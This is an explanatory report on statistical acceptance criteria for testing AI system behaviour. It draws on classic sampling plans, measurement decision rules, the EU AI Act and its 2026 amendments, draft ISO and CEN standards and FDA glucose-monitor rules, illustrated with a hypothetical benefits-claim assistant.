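# Statistical acceptance criteria for AI model behaviour in conformity testing

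## How conformity testing works and what a language model changes

A statistical acceptance criterion is a rule, fixed before testing begins, for deciding whether a set of test results is a pass or a fail. Manufacturers have used such rules since the 1920s, mostly to decide whether to accept a batch of goods after checking only part of it. The same kind of rule can apply to the behaviour of an AI system, such as how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice or how often an assistant in a public office recommends the wrong next step. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It can answer the same request differently on two occasions, and users will make requests that nobody thought of during testing. A single correct answer is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave in use, but testers can hope to establish a failure rate, with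 a known chance of being wrong.

This kind of testing is part of conformity assessment, the procedure for showing whether a product, process or system meets specified requirements. The field is much older than AI, and most of its tools can be applied to AI models, but several of its assumptions don't hold for them.

### From requirement to certificate

*Conformity assessment* (2020), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines the field's common vocabulary. A specified requirement is a "need or expectation that is stated", in detail or in general terms, and testing means determining a characteristic of the object being assessed according to a procedure.

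*Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) gives the example of a grocery scale that must show between 999.5 g and 1,000.5 g with a standard 1 kg weight on it. Eight international bodies issued this guide jointly as JCGM 106, and the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) republished it. To test the scale, a technician places the weight on it, follows the written procedure and records the reading. Someone then compares the reading with the two limits and decides whether the evidence demonstrates that the scale meets the requirement. If it does, the maker can declare that the scale conforms. ISO/IEC calls the statement certification when a body independent of both maker and buyer issues it.

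According to ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft guide to certification schemes, a laboratory's test report covers only the items it tested, but a certificate can cover the whole object of the assessment, for example every weighing scale of that type that leaves the factory. When the evidence is a sample, extending the conclusion from the tested scales to the untested ones relies heavily on statistics. The draft also provides for certificates that expire, and for certificates that stay valid only while the certifier keeps repeating some of the checks, a practice called surveillance.

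### Uncertainty about one item

Because no instrument reads perfectly, OIML's guide has two pairs of limits, tolerance limits for the true value and acceptance limits for the measured one. Suppose that the laboratory's result for one scale is 1,000.4 g, with an uncertainty of 0.2 g either way at about 95% coverage (these figures are invented). The result is below the upper limit of 1,000.5 g, but if measurement errors follow a normal distribution and nothing else is known about the scale, there is about a 16% chance that the true value is above it.

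A decision rule sets out in advance how to handle that chance. The simplest rule accepts any result inside the limits. *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), published by ILAC, the global association of bodies that accredit laboratories, puts this rule's risk of wrong acceptance at up to 50%, because a result exactly on the limit is as likely to come from a bad item as from a good one. A guard band lowers the risk by moving the acceptance limit inward. With a guard band equal to the full uncertainty, the laboratory accepts the scale only for results up to 1,000.3 g, and the risk drops below 2.5%. The risk is below 5% with a band of 0.83 times the uncertainty, and below 0.16% with a band of 1.5 times the uncertainty.

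The scale at 1,000.4 g now fails, although the odds are about five to one that it conforms. Any two-outcome rule that protects the buyer better will reject more good products. Some laboratories therefore add intermediate verdicts, a "conditional pass" just inside the limit and a "conditional fail" just outside. The band can also be placed beyond the limit, so that a result fails only if it exceeds the limit by more than the band. Police, for example, want high certainty that a driver broke the speed limit before they issue a ticket, and ILAC cites a worked case that sets the figure at 99.9%. Because the same result can pass with a narrow band and fail with a wide one, ILAC expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the rule before any measurement.

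ISO 10576, *Statistical methods* (2022), adds a third outcome, inconclusive, to conformity and non-conformity. The tester reports the measurement as an interval and compares it with the limits. An interval entirely inside the limits establishes conformity, and one entirely outside establishes non-conformity. If the interval straddles a limit, the tester measures again and combines the two results. If the combined interval still straddles the limit, the result is inconclusive.

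The scale that gave 1,000.4 g has an interval from 1,000.2 g to 1,000.6 g, so it goes to the second stage. A second result of 1,000.3 g would bring the average to 1,000.35 g and, if the two errors are independent, reduce the uncertainty to about 0.14 g. The interval would then end at 1,000.49 g, and the scale would narrowly conform. If the second result were 1,000.4 g, the test would still be inconclusive.

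*On Conformity Testing and the Use of Two Stage Procedures* (Holst, Thyregod and Wilrich, 2001) gives the reasoning behind this approach. Once a tester has declared an item conforming, a later, more precise measurement should not overturn the declaration. Items that only just conform will therefore often not be declared conforming, and the second stage is there to let some of them pass. ISO acknowledges that this slightly raises the chance of passing an item just beyond the limit. It also declines to give any rule for what to do after an inconclusive result. The lack of a rule is tolerable for scales, where another measurement takes a minute, but more serious for AI systems, because a few hundred test cases leave a wide interval around a failure rate, and both developer and certifier need to know beforehand whether "inconclusive" leads to more testing or to no certificate.

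### Variation between items

Even if a buyer of ten thousand scales measures a few of them perfectly, the buyer still doesn't know whether the rest are accurate. Checking them all may cost too much or take too long. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also notes in its statistics handbook that some tests destroy the product.

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed the classic sampling method for the Bell telephone system. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) uses probability theory to protect the buyer of a lot, a batch offered for acceptance at one time, with as little inspection as possible. *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) contains tables that Bell had already used extensively. An inspector draws n pieces at random from the lot, classes each as conforming or defective, and accepts the lot if no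 more than c are defective. The pair (n, c) is the sampling plan, and c is the acceptance number.

Two risks describe such a plan. The consumer's risk is the probability of accepting a lot whose share of defects stands exactly at the highest tolerable level. The producer's risk is the probability of stopping a lot of the quality that the factory normally achieves. In Dodge and Romig's worked case the lot holds 1,000 pieces, the tolerable level is 3% defective, the consumer's risk is 10% and the factory normally runs at 0.45% defective. Several plans give the buyer that same protection:

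| Sample size n | Acceptance number c | Producer's risk | Average pieces inspected per lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 28.7% | 340 |
| 170 | 2 | 4.2% | 205 |
| 325 | 6 | under 0.1% | 325 |

The last column counts all the pieces inspected, which include the sample and, if the sample stops the lot, all the remaining pieces. The smallest sample requires the most inspection because its rule of allowing no defects stops more than a quarter of ordinary lots. Dodge and Romig assumed that inspectors never overlook a defect and that they can fully inspect a stopped lot. Neither assumption holds for a language model, because the people and programs that judge its answers make mistakes and there are no remaining pieces to inspect.

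Acceptance sampling spread with the Second World War. Bell Laboratories staff, including Dodge and Romig, did much of the early work on sampling plans for war material, according to *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982). *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012* (Göb, Uhlig and Colson, 2021) traces the later history. The US military standard MIL-STD-105A arose in 1950 as a compromise between Army and Navy schemes, was revised in 1958, 1961 and 1963, and became the international standard ISO 2859 in 1974 with minor changes. The revisions mostly changed wording and arrangement and left the sampling tables as they were. ISO later split the standard into a series, with one part for a continuing run of lots from an identifiable process and another for isolated lots. The method also applies to items that are not physical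 objects. A newer standard, ISO 28596 (2022), covers audits of internal controls and misstatements in accounting records, a use fairly close to sampling decisions on paper files.

This tradition conflicts somewhat with the one that produced guard bands. Dodge and Romig used the number of defects to decide what the inspector should do next, not to estimate how good a lot was. ISO 10576 warns that acceptance sampling and conformity assessment have fundamentally different objectives and treat risk differently, even though the arithmetic looks similar. Göb and colleagues try to join the two by treating the share of defects in a lot or process as the quantity to measure, with sampling error in place of measurement error. They want sampling standards to report how likely it is that the lot conforms, as well as whether to accept it.

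That probability is easy to confuse with the consumer's risk. *Acceptance Sampling Plans Based on Conformance Probability* (2024) gives the example of a plan that accepts 95% of good lots and 25% of bad ones. If one lot in five is bad to begin with, 6.2% of the accepted lots are bad. If only one in twenty-five is bad, the figure is 1.1%. This is the figure buyers most want to know, but it depends on how common bad lots were before the test. Factories can get that from past inspections. A new kind of AI system rarely has a comparable record, so the consumer's risk, which doesn't require one, is more usable, although it should not be mistaken for the probability that a certified system is bad.

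### An assistant that reads benefit claims

Suppose a benefits office uses an assistant that runs on a language model. The assistant reads a claim and its attached documents, then recommends granting the claim, asking the claimant for more evidence, or referring the claim to a caseworker. (The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk.) The unit, which testers count as conforming or not, is one recommendation on one claim. Recommending a grant when the documents show an income above the legal ceiling is clearly a failure, but many other cases are less clear.

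The assistant's recommendations can vary for three reasons.

Repeated runs of a single prompt can produce different outputs. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next fragments of text, and the software usually picks among them at random. Even with the randomness switched off, small differences in how the servers order their arithmetic can change the choice when two fragments are almost equally likely. Averaging suits repeated readings on a laboratory scale because much of their scatter comes from the measurement, but the variation between an assistant's runs is part of the product. Each claimant gets only one run, so an average over twenty runs does not help someone whose run went wrong.

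Prompts also differ. Claims vary in facts, length and language, and two people with identical circumstances will describe them in different words. A model may handle one description well and the other badly.

The third source is the context, which is everything the model receives besides the claim. It includes the office's standing instructions, the passages of regulation that the software looks up, and earlier messages in the same session. If a manager adds a paragraph about fraud to the instructions, the recommendation for an identical claim can change.

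A test that confuses these sources can badly misestimate the failure rate. Suppose two assistants each fail on 2% of recommendations overall, with the context held fixed. The first always fails on the same 2% of claims and never on the rest, while the second has a 2% chance of failing on any claim each time it is run. A tester who picks one claim at random and runs it a hundred times has a 98% chance of seeing no failures from the first assistant and about a 13% chance of seeing none from the second. A hundred freshly drawn claims, run once each, would produce two failures on average from either assistant. The tester therefore needs fresh claims, not reruns, to estimate the overall rate. Reruns show whether failures are concentrated on particular claims, which the overall rate conceals. If they are, an affected claimant who applies again will get the same wrong answer.

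Discretion is separate from all three. Behaviour is discretionary where the model should weigh considerations and more than one response may be acceptable. Whether variation in such behaviour is a defect depends on the requirement. Suppose a claimant's proof of rent is three months old. It is reasonable to ask for a newer one or to refer the claim to a caseworker who may know the landlord, and experienced staff would probably split on it too. If the assistant asks in 60 runs out of 100 and refers in 40, its behaviour varies a great deal, but it has no failures as long as the requirement accepts both steps. If the office also requires that like claims receive like treatment, the same 60–40 split becomes a problem, which testers can detect only by comparing recommendations with each other.

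Inspectors already use judgement in conformity testing. Dodge and Romig allowed them to class a piece by "accepted standards of good workmanship", and ISO/IEC's vocabulary allows an inspection to rest on professional judgement when the requirement is general. The benefits assistant differs from the products inspected in those cases because it also exercises judgement, which makes it harder to say what a certificate could establish.

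### A process more than a lot

*Acceptance Sampling Plans Based on Conformance Probability* distinguishes between the conformity of a single item, of a lot, and of the process that produced them. In the benefits office, an item is one recommendation. A lot could be the assistant's recommendations on a backlog of 40,000 claims that it worked through overnight. The older methods would work almost unchanged for deciding whether to release that lot, because the recommendations already exist, a definite share of them is wrong, and staff with enough time could count the errors exactly.

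Certifying the assistant itself means judging the process that produces its recommendations, because most of the recommendations the certificate would cover will not exist until a claim arrives. Göb and colleagues define the quality of a process as the probability that any given unit is defective, which no finite amount of checking can determine exactly. Their model, which follows ISO 2859-1, also requires the process to be stable, meaning that each unit is equally likely to be defective and no unit affects the next.

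A language model meets that condition rather well in that, with its version and settings frozen, nothing in it wears out the way a cutting tool does. It meets the condition poorly in that the benefits office does not control who applies, whereas a factory largely controls what goes into its machines. A change in the law or a wave of redundancies at a local employer can alter the mix of claims within weeks, and the failure rate with it, even though the software stays the same. A failure rate therefore has a definite meaning only for the assistant and its context together with a target population, which is the set of situations in which the office will use the assistant and how often each occurs.

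An acceptance criterion for the assistant has to be complete before the first test case runs. It defines a failure and the unit for counting failures, and it sets p₀, the highest permitted long-run share of failing units. It specifies the sampling plan (n, c), with its consumer's risk β and producer's risk α, as well as the target population and how testers draw cases and contexts from it. It also names the scorer, the person or model that labels each recommendation as acceptable or not. Finally, it states what follows an inconclusive result, if the criterion allows one, and the date or changes after which a pass no longer holds.

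## What laws and draft standards say about statistical criteria

The EU's AI Act comes close to requiring a statistical acceptance criterion. Makers of high-risk AI systems must set their limits before they test, but they choose the limits themselves. The technical standards meant to supply the details are mostly still drafts, and the drafts also leave that choice open.

### The wording of the Act

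The Act places most duties on the provider. This is the company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 9*, a consolidated text from July 2026, requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks throughout the system's life. Before marketing the system or putting it into service, the provider must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose.

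The Act doesn't define "probabilistic threshold". The most natural reading is a limit on how often something goes wrong (the permitted failure rate p₀), such as a wrong recommendation on at most 2% of benefit claims. The term could also cover a limit on the chance that the test gives a wrong result, such as a consumer's risk of 5%. Many classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1 that resembles a probability, and the developer chooses the score above which the system acts. On a weaker reading, setting that cut-off would be enough, even though it wouldn't limit failures. This reading fits badly with a duty to test a system *against* the threshold, but the wording doesn't clearly exclude it.

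Article 9 also requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole, but it gives no scale for that judgement.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, according to the Act's preamble (Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*). A level that suits a tool for sorting post may therefore be far too low for one that reads benefit claims.

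Article 15 requires the provider to declare the accuracy level and the metric in the instructions for use, but not the number of test cases or the uncertainty. Without these the accuracy figure is hard to interpret, because 98% could mean 49 correct answers out of 50 or 4,900 out of 5,000. The 95% confidence bound on the true failure rate is about 9% for the small test and about 2.4% for the large one. This bound is an upper limit calculated by a method that is right in 95% of repeated tests.

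Article 15 requires the Commission to work with metrology and benchmarking authorities to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but it sets no deadline and does not require providers to use them.

### Who carries out the assessment

The benefits assistant falls under Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses in eight areas. For seven of them, including essential public services, the European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes internal control, a procedure with no outside certifier. As described in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its own technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and checks that the development process matches the documentation. One organisation can therefore set the threshold, choose the cases, score the answers and decide that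 the result is good enough. Authorities may look at the file later, but the provider doesn't need their approval first.

The eighth area is biometrics, such as identifying people by their faces. The provider may use internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or, where applicable, common specifications. A harmonised standard is a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, and a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Common specifications are substitutes that the Commission can adopt. If neither exists, or the provider has not applied them in full, a notified body must examine the quality management system and the documentation. A notified body is an independent certifier designated by a national authority.

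AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts, follows the procedure for the product, with the AI requirements added. Parliament and Council rewrote this part of the law in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, reproduces from the Official Journal as *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A manufacturer that could previously certify its own product doesn't have to bring in a notified body merely because the product contains a high-risk AI component. The Commission may also limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 where the product's own rules protect people equally well.

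### Why the model alone has no conformity assessment

These procedures all apply to high-risk AI systems. A general-purpose model, such as the language model inside the benefits assistant, is legally distinct from an AI system. Recital 97, also on the Future of Life Institute's site, describes models as essential components that "do not constitute AI systems on their own". They become systems when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission applies the same reasoning to AI agents. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, and it counts as a system because it usually has some form of interface.

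The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, but they do not include the conformity assessment in Article 43. A model goes through that assessment only when a provider builds it into a system with a high-risk use, so two offices that buy the same model and build different high-risk assistants need two assessments.

This division makes statistical sense because the failure rate depends on the context and the target population, and the model's developer knows neither the office's instructions nor its claimants. A developer's published score on general reasoning questions cannot replace a test on claims. But the office's supplier may know little about how the model works or when its developer will change it. The 2026 amendments therefore require the supplier of the model and the provider of the high-risk system to agree in writing on the information,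 technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Breaches can now lead to fines. Free and open-source tools are exempt from this duty unless they are general-purpose models.

A company that turns someone else's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one becomes the provider of the high-risk system. The original provider must then give the new provider documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing, unless it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

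### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The requirements in Articles 9 and 15 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation postponed them. According to the law firm Cooley, that regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later.

| Type of system | Articles 9 and 15 apply from |
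|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as deciding on benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The legislators did not postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 43, which sets out the procedure for checking compliance. Article 43 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general date given in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The requirements it is used to check apply more than a year later.

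The Act will generally apply to systems already in use by the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits office that installs its assistant in 2027, before the December date, could run it for almost three years before Article 9 requires anyone to test it against a threshold.

The amending regulation attributes the delay partly to late standards and partly to late national arrangements for supervision and conformity assessment. Many providers had apparently counted on the standards for guidance, but the drafts will give them less on statistical criteria than they may have hoped for.

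### The European drafts on risk and accuracy

The standard closest to Article 9 is prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management* (2026), which two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, drafted at the Commission's request. They sent it to their national members for comment in May 2026. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, still listed it as under development in July. The only finished standard on the sheet that was written expressly for the Act concerned quality management systems.

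The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". It describes how to set and update these criteria, first for individual risks and then for the system as a whole. It also has clauses on test plans and test reports, and an annex on the objective evidence behind the criteria. Under its definitions, a test report "may contain statistical analysis" but does not have to.

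The draft defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A failure rate measures only part of that probability, and not the severity. If the assistant wrongly recommends a grant, the office may lose money that it can later reclaim, but if it wrongly sends a destitute claimant away for more papers, the claimant may be unable to pay the rent. An overall limit of 2% would treat the two errors alike. An advantage of the draft leaving the numbers open is that a provider could set a different limit for each error.

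The draft's sentence about acceptable levels follows the scope section of ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, almost word for word. The draft also borrows a definition from that standard. A general standard can hardly set one acceptable level of risk for pacemakers, thermometers and hospital beds, or for all AI systems. Regulators and more specialised standards have supplied numbers for some medical products, but providers of AI systems mostly have no equivalent source.

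prEN 18229-4, StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, covers accuracy. The series originally had two parts, with accuracy and robustness together in Part 2. In 2026 the committee divided it differently, so Part 2 now covers transparency and Part 4 covers accuracy. Older documents that cite 18229-2 for accuracy therefore refer to text that has since moved. The May draft of prEN 18228 still refers to Part 1 by its former title.

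Part 4 is to provide terminology, requirements and guidance on accuracy for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market. Providers can use a standard with that scope to choose and report a metric, but it is unlikely to contain a minimum accuracy for reading benefit claims.

Once the Official Journal cites such a standard, a provider that follows it will have the presumption of conformity. Under the current draft of prEN 18228, a provider would gain this presumption by setting criteria in the proper way and meeting them. An assistant with a limit of 5% and one with a limit of 0.5% could therefore both benefit from it.

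### A pass rule without a sample size

The international drafts are more explicit about statistics. ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), explains how to assess whether a neural network is robust, meaning that it maintains its performance under any circumstances. Voting on the draft had closed by June 2026, according to ISO/IEC, but the standard had not been published.

One of its methods alters test inputs slightly and counts how often the system responds badly. A tester might swap neighbouring letters in a text to imitate typing errors, or add a random web address at the end, and see whether the output changes. Before testing, the organisation sets a threshold for the failure rate that takes account of the task, the circumstances of use and existing good practice, and must justify the choice in its documentation. If the failure rate is below the threshold, the system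 counts as robust in that respect.

This rule is an acceptance criterion, but it is incomplete because it compares the measured rate directly with the threshold and sets neither a confidence level nor a minimum number of test cases. If the threshold is 2% and the provider runs ten cases, the system passes only if none of them fails. A system with a true failure rate of 10% would pass that test about 35% of the time. It would almost certainly fail a test of a thousand cases, but a system with a true rate of exactly 2% would still pass 47% of the time, because up to 19 failures are allowed. Making the test even larger would leave this consumer's risk near one half. A laboratory faces much the same risk when it accepts every scale that reads inside the limits without a guard band.

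An organisation that sets no threshold at the start of a project must set one during development, "considering a baseline performance evaluation". It may therefore measure how well the system performs and then choose a threshold that the system can meet. The threshold is still set before the formal test, as Article 9 requires, but it may reflect what the developer achieved more than what users need.

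The draft defines stability as invariant output when the input changes in a specified way. This is also difficult to test in language models, because their output can vary even when the input stays the same. If the assistant splits 60–40 between two acceptable steps, as with the old proof of rent, two runs on the unchanged claim will differ 48% of the time. A tester who adds a typing error and sees a different recommendation cannot tell whether the error caused it. Repeated runs of the original claim would show how much the output already varied. Stability tests also do not measure correctness, since a system passes if it gives the same wrong answer with and without the typing error.

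The draft describes a different method for rare failures. This method uses simulation to estimate the probability of a violation and compares the estimate with a critical probability, which the user again sets. The draft restricts two more methods, based on the geometry of the network's data, to comparing one model with another, because their results mean little on their own.

### Acceptance sampling for classifiers

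The draft technical report ISO/DTR 24962, *Sampling-based conformity assessment*, is the most direct link between the factory tradition of sampling and AI. It was in the approval phase in June 2026. It covers any process that produces separate physical or digital units that can be assessed for conformity, and it gives AI-based classification systems as an example.

Each unit is a pair made up of the object to be classified and the class that the system assigned to it. The unit conforms if the classification is correct. If the benefits assistant sorts claims into "grant", "ask for evidence" and "refer", each unit is one claim and its assigned label. An inspector can then apply a sampling plan (n, c) to the pairs, much as Bell's inspectors did to telephone parts. The report usually assumes a binomial distribution, in which every unit has the same chance of failing. ISO acknowledges that this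 assumption suits a process better than a finite lot, which is convenient for certifying an AI system.

Most of the report is about using prior information, meaning what the parties know about quality before the inspection. In one approach, the user states which lots count as conforming and what risk is tolerable, then calculates the sample size and the acceptance number. This risk is the chance that an accepted lot is bad, which differs from the consumer's risk in a classic sampling plan. A second approach weighs the benefits of acceptance against the costs of testing, recalls and harm. A third, for a series of lots, updates earlier results and gives older data less weight. For an AI system, the prior information might come from an earlier version, if the provider can show that the new one behaves similarly.

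The definition of the unit works only where each object has a correct class. The claim with the three-month-old proof of rent has no single correct class, so someone would first have to decide which classes are acceptable and redefine conformity as matching any of them. The definition also doesn't work for a free-text explanation to the claimant, because it has no class.

The report leaves out inspection error, as do Dodge and Romig's tables. ISO reserves both inspection error and measurement error for later work. If a reviewer overlooks one wrong classification in five and never objects to a correct one, a true failure rate of 2.5% would be measured as 2%, which could turn a fail into a pass.

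### Where a confidence bound decides: glucose monitors

US medical device regulation includes an example of a complete rule. A continuous glucose monitor is a small sensor that people with diabetes wear under the skin, and some models send their readings to an insulin pump that adjusts the dose automatically. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first monitor designed to work with other devices in this way. Its regulation for these monitors, section 862.1355 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, itself sets the accuracy limits.

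The manufacturer runs a clinical study and pairs each reading with a laboratory measurement of blood taken at the same time. It then calculates the share of readings that are close enough to the laboratory value. That share does not have to exceed the limit by itself. Its lower 95% confidence bound does. For adults the limits are:

| Monitor's reading | Permitted distance from the laboratory value | Lower bound must exceed |
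|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | 15 mg/dL | 85% |
| Below 70 mg/dL | 40 mg/dL | 98% |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | 15% | 70% |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | 40% | 99% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | 15% | 80% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | 40% | 99% |
| Whole range | 20% | 87% |

The first row sets a lower bound of 85% on good readings, which permits a failure rate of up to 15%. The limits are strict for large errors, which could lead to a dangerous dose, and more lenient for small ones.

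The regulation doesn't need to prescribe a number of readings for these limits, because the bound already depends on that number. With 100 readings below 70 mg/dL, at least 92 would have to be within 15 mg/dL of the laboratory value. With 1,000 readings, about 870 would be enough. Both figures assume independent readings, but several readings from one wearer are not independent, and a proper analysis has to allow for that. A manufacturer with a small study must show better results, whereas under the rule in DIS 24029-3 a small study can make it easier for a bad system to pass.

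Two further conditions allow no failures. When the monitor reads below 70, no laboratory value may be above 180, and when it reads above 180, no laboratory value may be below 70. These are sampling plans with an acceptance number of zero (c = 0) and no stated sample size (n), so they become harder to meet as the study grows, which gives a manufacturer some reason to keep it small.

The FDA could write such a rule because a laboratory can determine what a person's blood glucose was and doctors broadly agree on which errors are dangerous. It has been less specific about AI. In the same year, it authorised software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. In a study of 900 patients done before the authorisation, the software correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild disease. The regulation for this type of software, section 886.1100, requires manufacturers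 to evaluate sensitivity (the share of diseased patients the software detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), but sets no minimum for either.

### What the AI Act leaves open

A provider in the EU could adopt an FDA-style rule and commit to releasing its benefits assistant only if the upper 95% confidence bound on the rate of wrong recommendations is below 2%. This would fit well with Article 9's requirement that thresholds be defined in advance. A competitor could require only that fewer than 5% of 50 test claims go wrong, and argue that this too is appropriate to the intended purpose. Neither the Act nor the published parts of the drafts contain a permitted failure rate, sample size or confidence level that would settle whether it is.

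The Commission must issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, and it could adopt common specifications if standards fail to appear. Either might narrow the range. For now, both providers could complete internal control and sign the same declaration of conformity. A benefits office comparing the two products would see an accuracy figure in each set of instructions, possibly without the number of cases each figure is based on.

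## Defining a failure and setting the permitted rate

A provider that chooses its own threshold has to decide what to count before deciding how many failures to allow. The choice of unit can change the reported failure rate by a factor of twenty, and it is easy to overlook because every resulting rate is accurate.

### What the rate is a share of

Suppose the benefits office adds a chat service where claimants ask the assistant questions, and a typical conversation contains 20 responses. If 0.1% of responses are wrong and the failures are independent, the chance that a conversation contains at least one wrong response is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. The provider could report either the 0.1% or the 2% as its failure rate. Across 20,000 claim recommendations a month, a 0.1% failure rate produces 20 wrong ones. A claimant whose case is reviewed monthly receives 60 recommendations in five years,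 and the chance that at least one is wrong is about 6%.

The 2% figure depends on the failures being independent. If the assistant misreads a claimant's situation at the start and repeats the mistake in all 20 responses, the failures are concentrated in fewer conversations, and as few as 0.1% of conversations may contain any. A failure rate of 0.1% per response is therefore compatible with anything from 0.1% to 2% per conversation, so testers who want the rate per conversation have to test whole conversations.

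The AI Act's definition of risk refers to the probability of harm but doesn't specify the event whose probability counts. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, compare this to a weather forecast. A 40% chance of rain may mean that it rains on 40% of such days, or that it will rain for about 40% of the day, in which case some rain is almost certain. Similarly, a system may be very unlikely to cause harm in a given interaction but nearly certain to cause harm at least once within a year. They call it "risk hacking" when a provider picks whichever reading suits it. For example, a provider could almost halve its failure rate per response by having the assistant follow every answer with a separate message asking whether it helped, because that message is hardly ever wrong.

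They propose requiring estimates under several readings. An acceptance criterion must still specify which one decides the result, and the best choice is usually the unit in which the harm occurs. A claimant who gets 19 right answers and one wrong deadline may still miss the deadline, so the chat service should count conversations. This makes the limit much stricter, since 0.1% per conversation allows only about 0.005% per response if failures are independent. The definition must also cover corrections. If the assistant gives a wrong deadline in its fourth response and corrects it in its sixth, the conversation arguably hasn't failed, even though the fourth response has.

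### Severity classes

For the assistant's main task, a recommendation fails if it is not among the steps that a written rule accepts for that claim. Some of these failures do far more damage than others. US military sampling standards sorted defects into critical, major and minor, and the FDA's rule for glucose monitors is stricter about large errors than small ones. The benefits office could set separate limits in the same way (these are invented):

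| Class | Example | Limit | Failures a month at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Asks a claimant with no income for documents already on file, which delays payment | 0.05% | 10 |
| Major | Recommends a grant although income is above the ceiling | 0.5% | 100 |
| Minor | Recommends an acceptable step but cites the wrong paragraph | 3% | 600 |

Sorting failures this way requires only a ranking, which is much easier than putting a number on each harm. A loss of privacy may leave no visible trace, and a home can be worth more to its owner than to the market. In its impact assessment for the AI Act, the Commission stated that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least not in money. Gasiola and colleagues accept that money is a poor measure for some rights, but argue that an ordered scale, from low to very high, is still possible.

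The main alternative to separate limits is expected risk, which multiplies the probability of each harm by its severity and adds up the results. This produces a single convenient score, but it lets improvements in one class of failure offset deterioration in another. Suppose a critical failure counts 100 times as much as a minor one. An assistant with 0.01% critical and 3% minor failures gets the same score as one with 0.03% critical and 1% minor failures, although the first has two critical failures a month and the second has six. Expected risk can also make an extremely severe harm look acceptable because it is rare.

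Gasiola and colleagues read the AI Act as following a "severity-first" approach, which means assessing how bad a harm would be before considering how likely it is. When resources are limited, a provider that starts with probability and examines only common failures may never look closely at a rare failure that ruins someone. An acceptance criterion can follow the severity-first approach if its severity classes are fixed before anyone has seen the failure rates.

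Separate limits increase the provider's risk. If each of three independent tests has a 5% chance of rejecting a good system, the chance that at least one rejects it is about 14%. The consumer's risk does not increase in this way. A system whose critical failure rate is at the limit must pass the critical test to be accepted, so its chance of passing overall can't exceed its chance of passing that test.

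Some failures may seem too serious for any limit above zero. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes this position on the gravest risks from the most advanced models, calling them "absolute" and recognising no benefit that would justify relaxing reasonable efforts to avoid them. In a test, a zero limit can only mean that one observed failure is enough to reject the system. Observing no failures doesn't show that the true rate is zero.

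### Dividing a risk budget

A provider may also need to divide one limit among the different conditions in which the system works. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose treating the permitted rate as a budget. The tester multiplies the failure rate in each condition by its exposure, meaning how often the condition occurs in use, and adds up the results:

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ ≤ p₀

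Here wᵢ is the exposure to condition i and pᵢ is the failure rate in that condition. Their example is a car's emergency braking system, whose camera may suffer from glare, a scratched lens or sensor noise. A scratched lens causes many failures whenever it occurs, but it occurs seldom, so its share of the budget can stay small. For the benefits assistant, a total budget of 0.5% for major failures might look like this:

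| Type of claim | Share of claims | Limit for this type | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed, in the office's main language | 80% | 0.2% | 0.16% |
| With handwritten documents | 15% | 1% | 0.15% |
| In another language | 5% | 3% | 0.15% |

The total is 0.46%, which is within the budget, but it depends on the mix of claims. If claims in other languages rose to 15% and typed claims fell to 70%, the total would be 0.74% even though the assistant still met every separate limit. Separate tests for glare and for scratches can also miss a failure that occurs only when both are present.

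The budget also creates a fairness problem. It allows people who write in another language a failure rate 15 times that of the majority because there are few of them. An office that finds this difference unacceptable needs to cap each group's rate as well as the total.

### Four choices behind an accuracy figure

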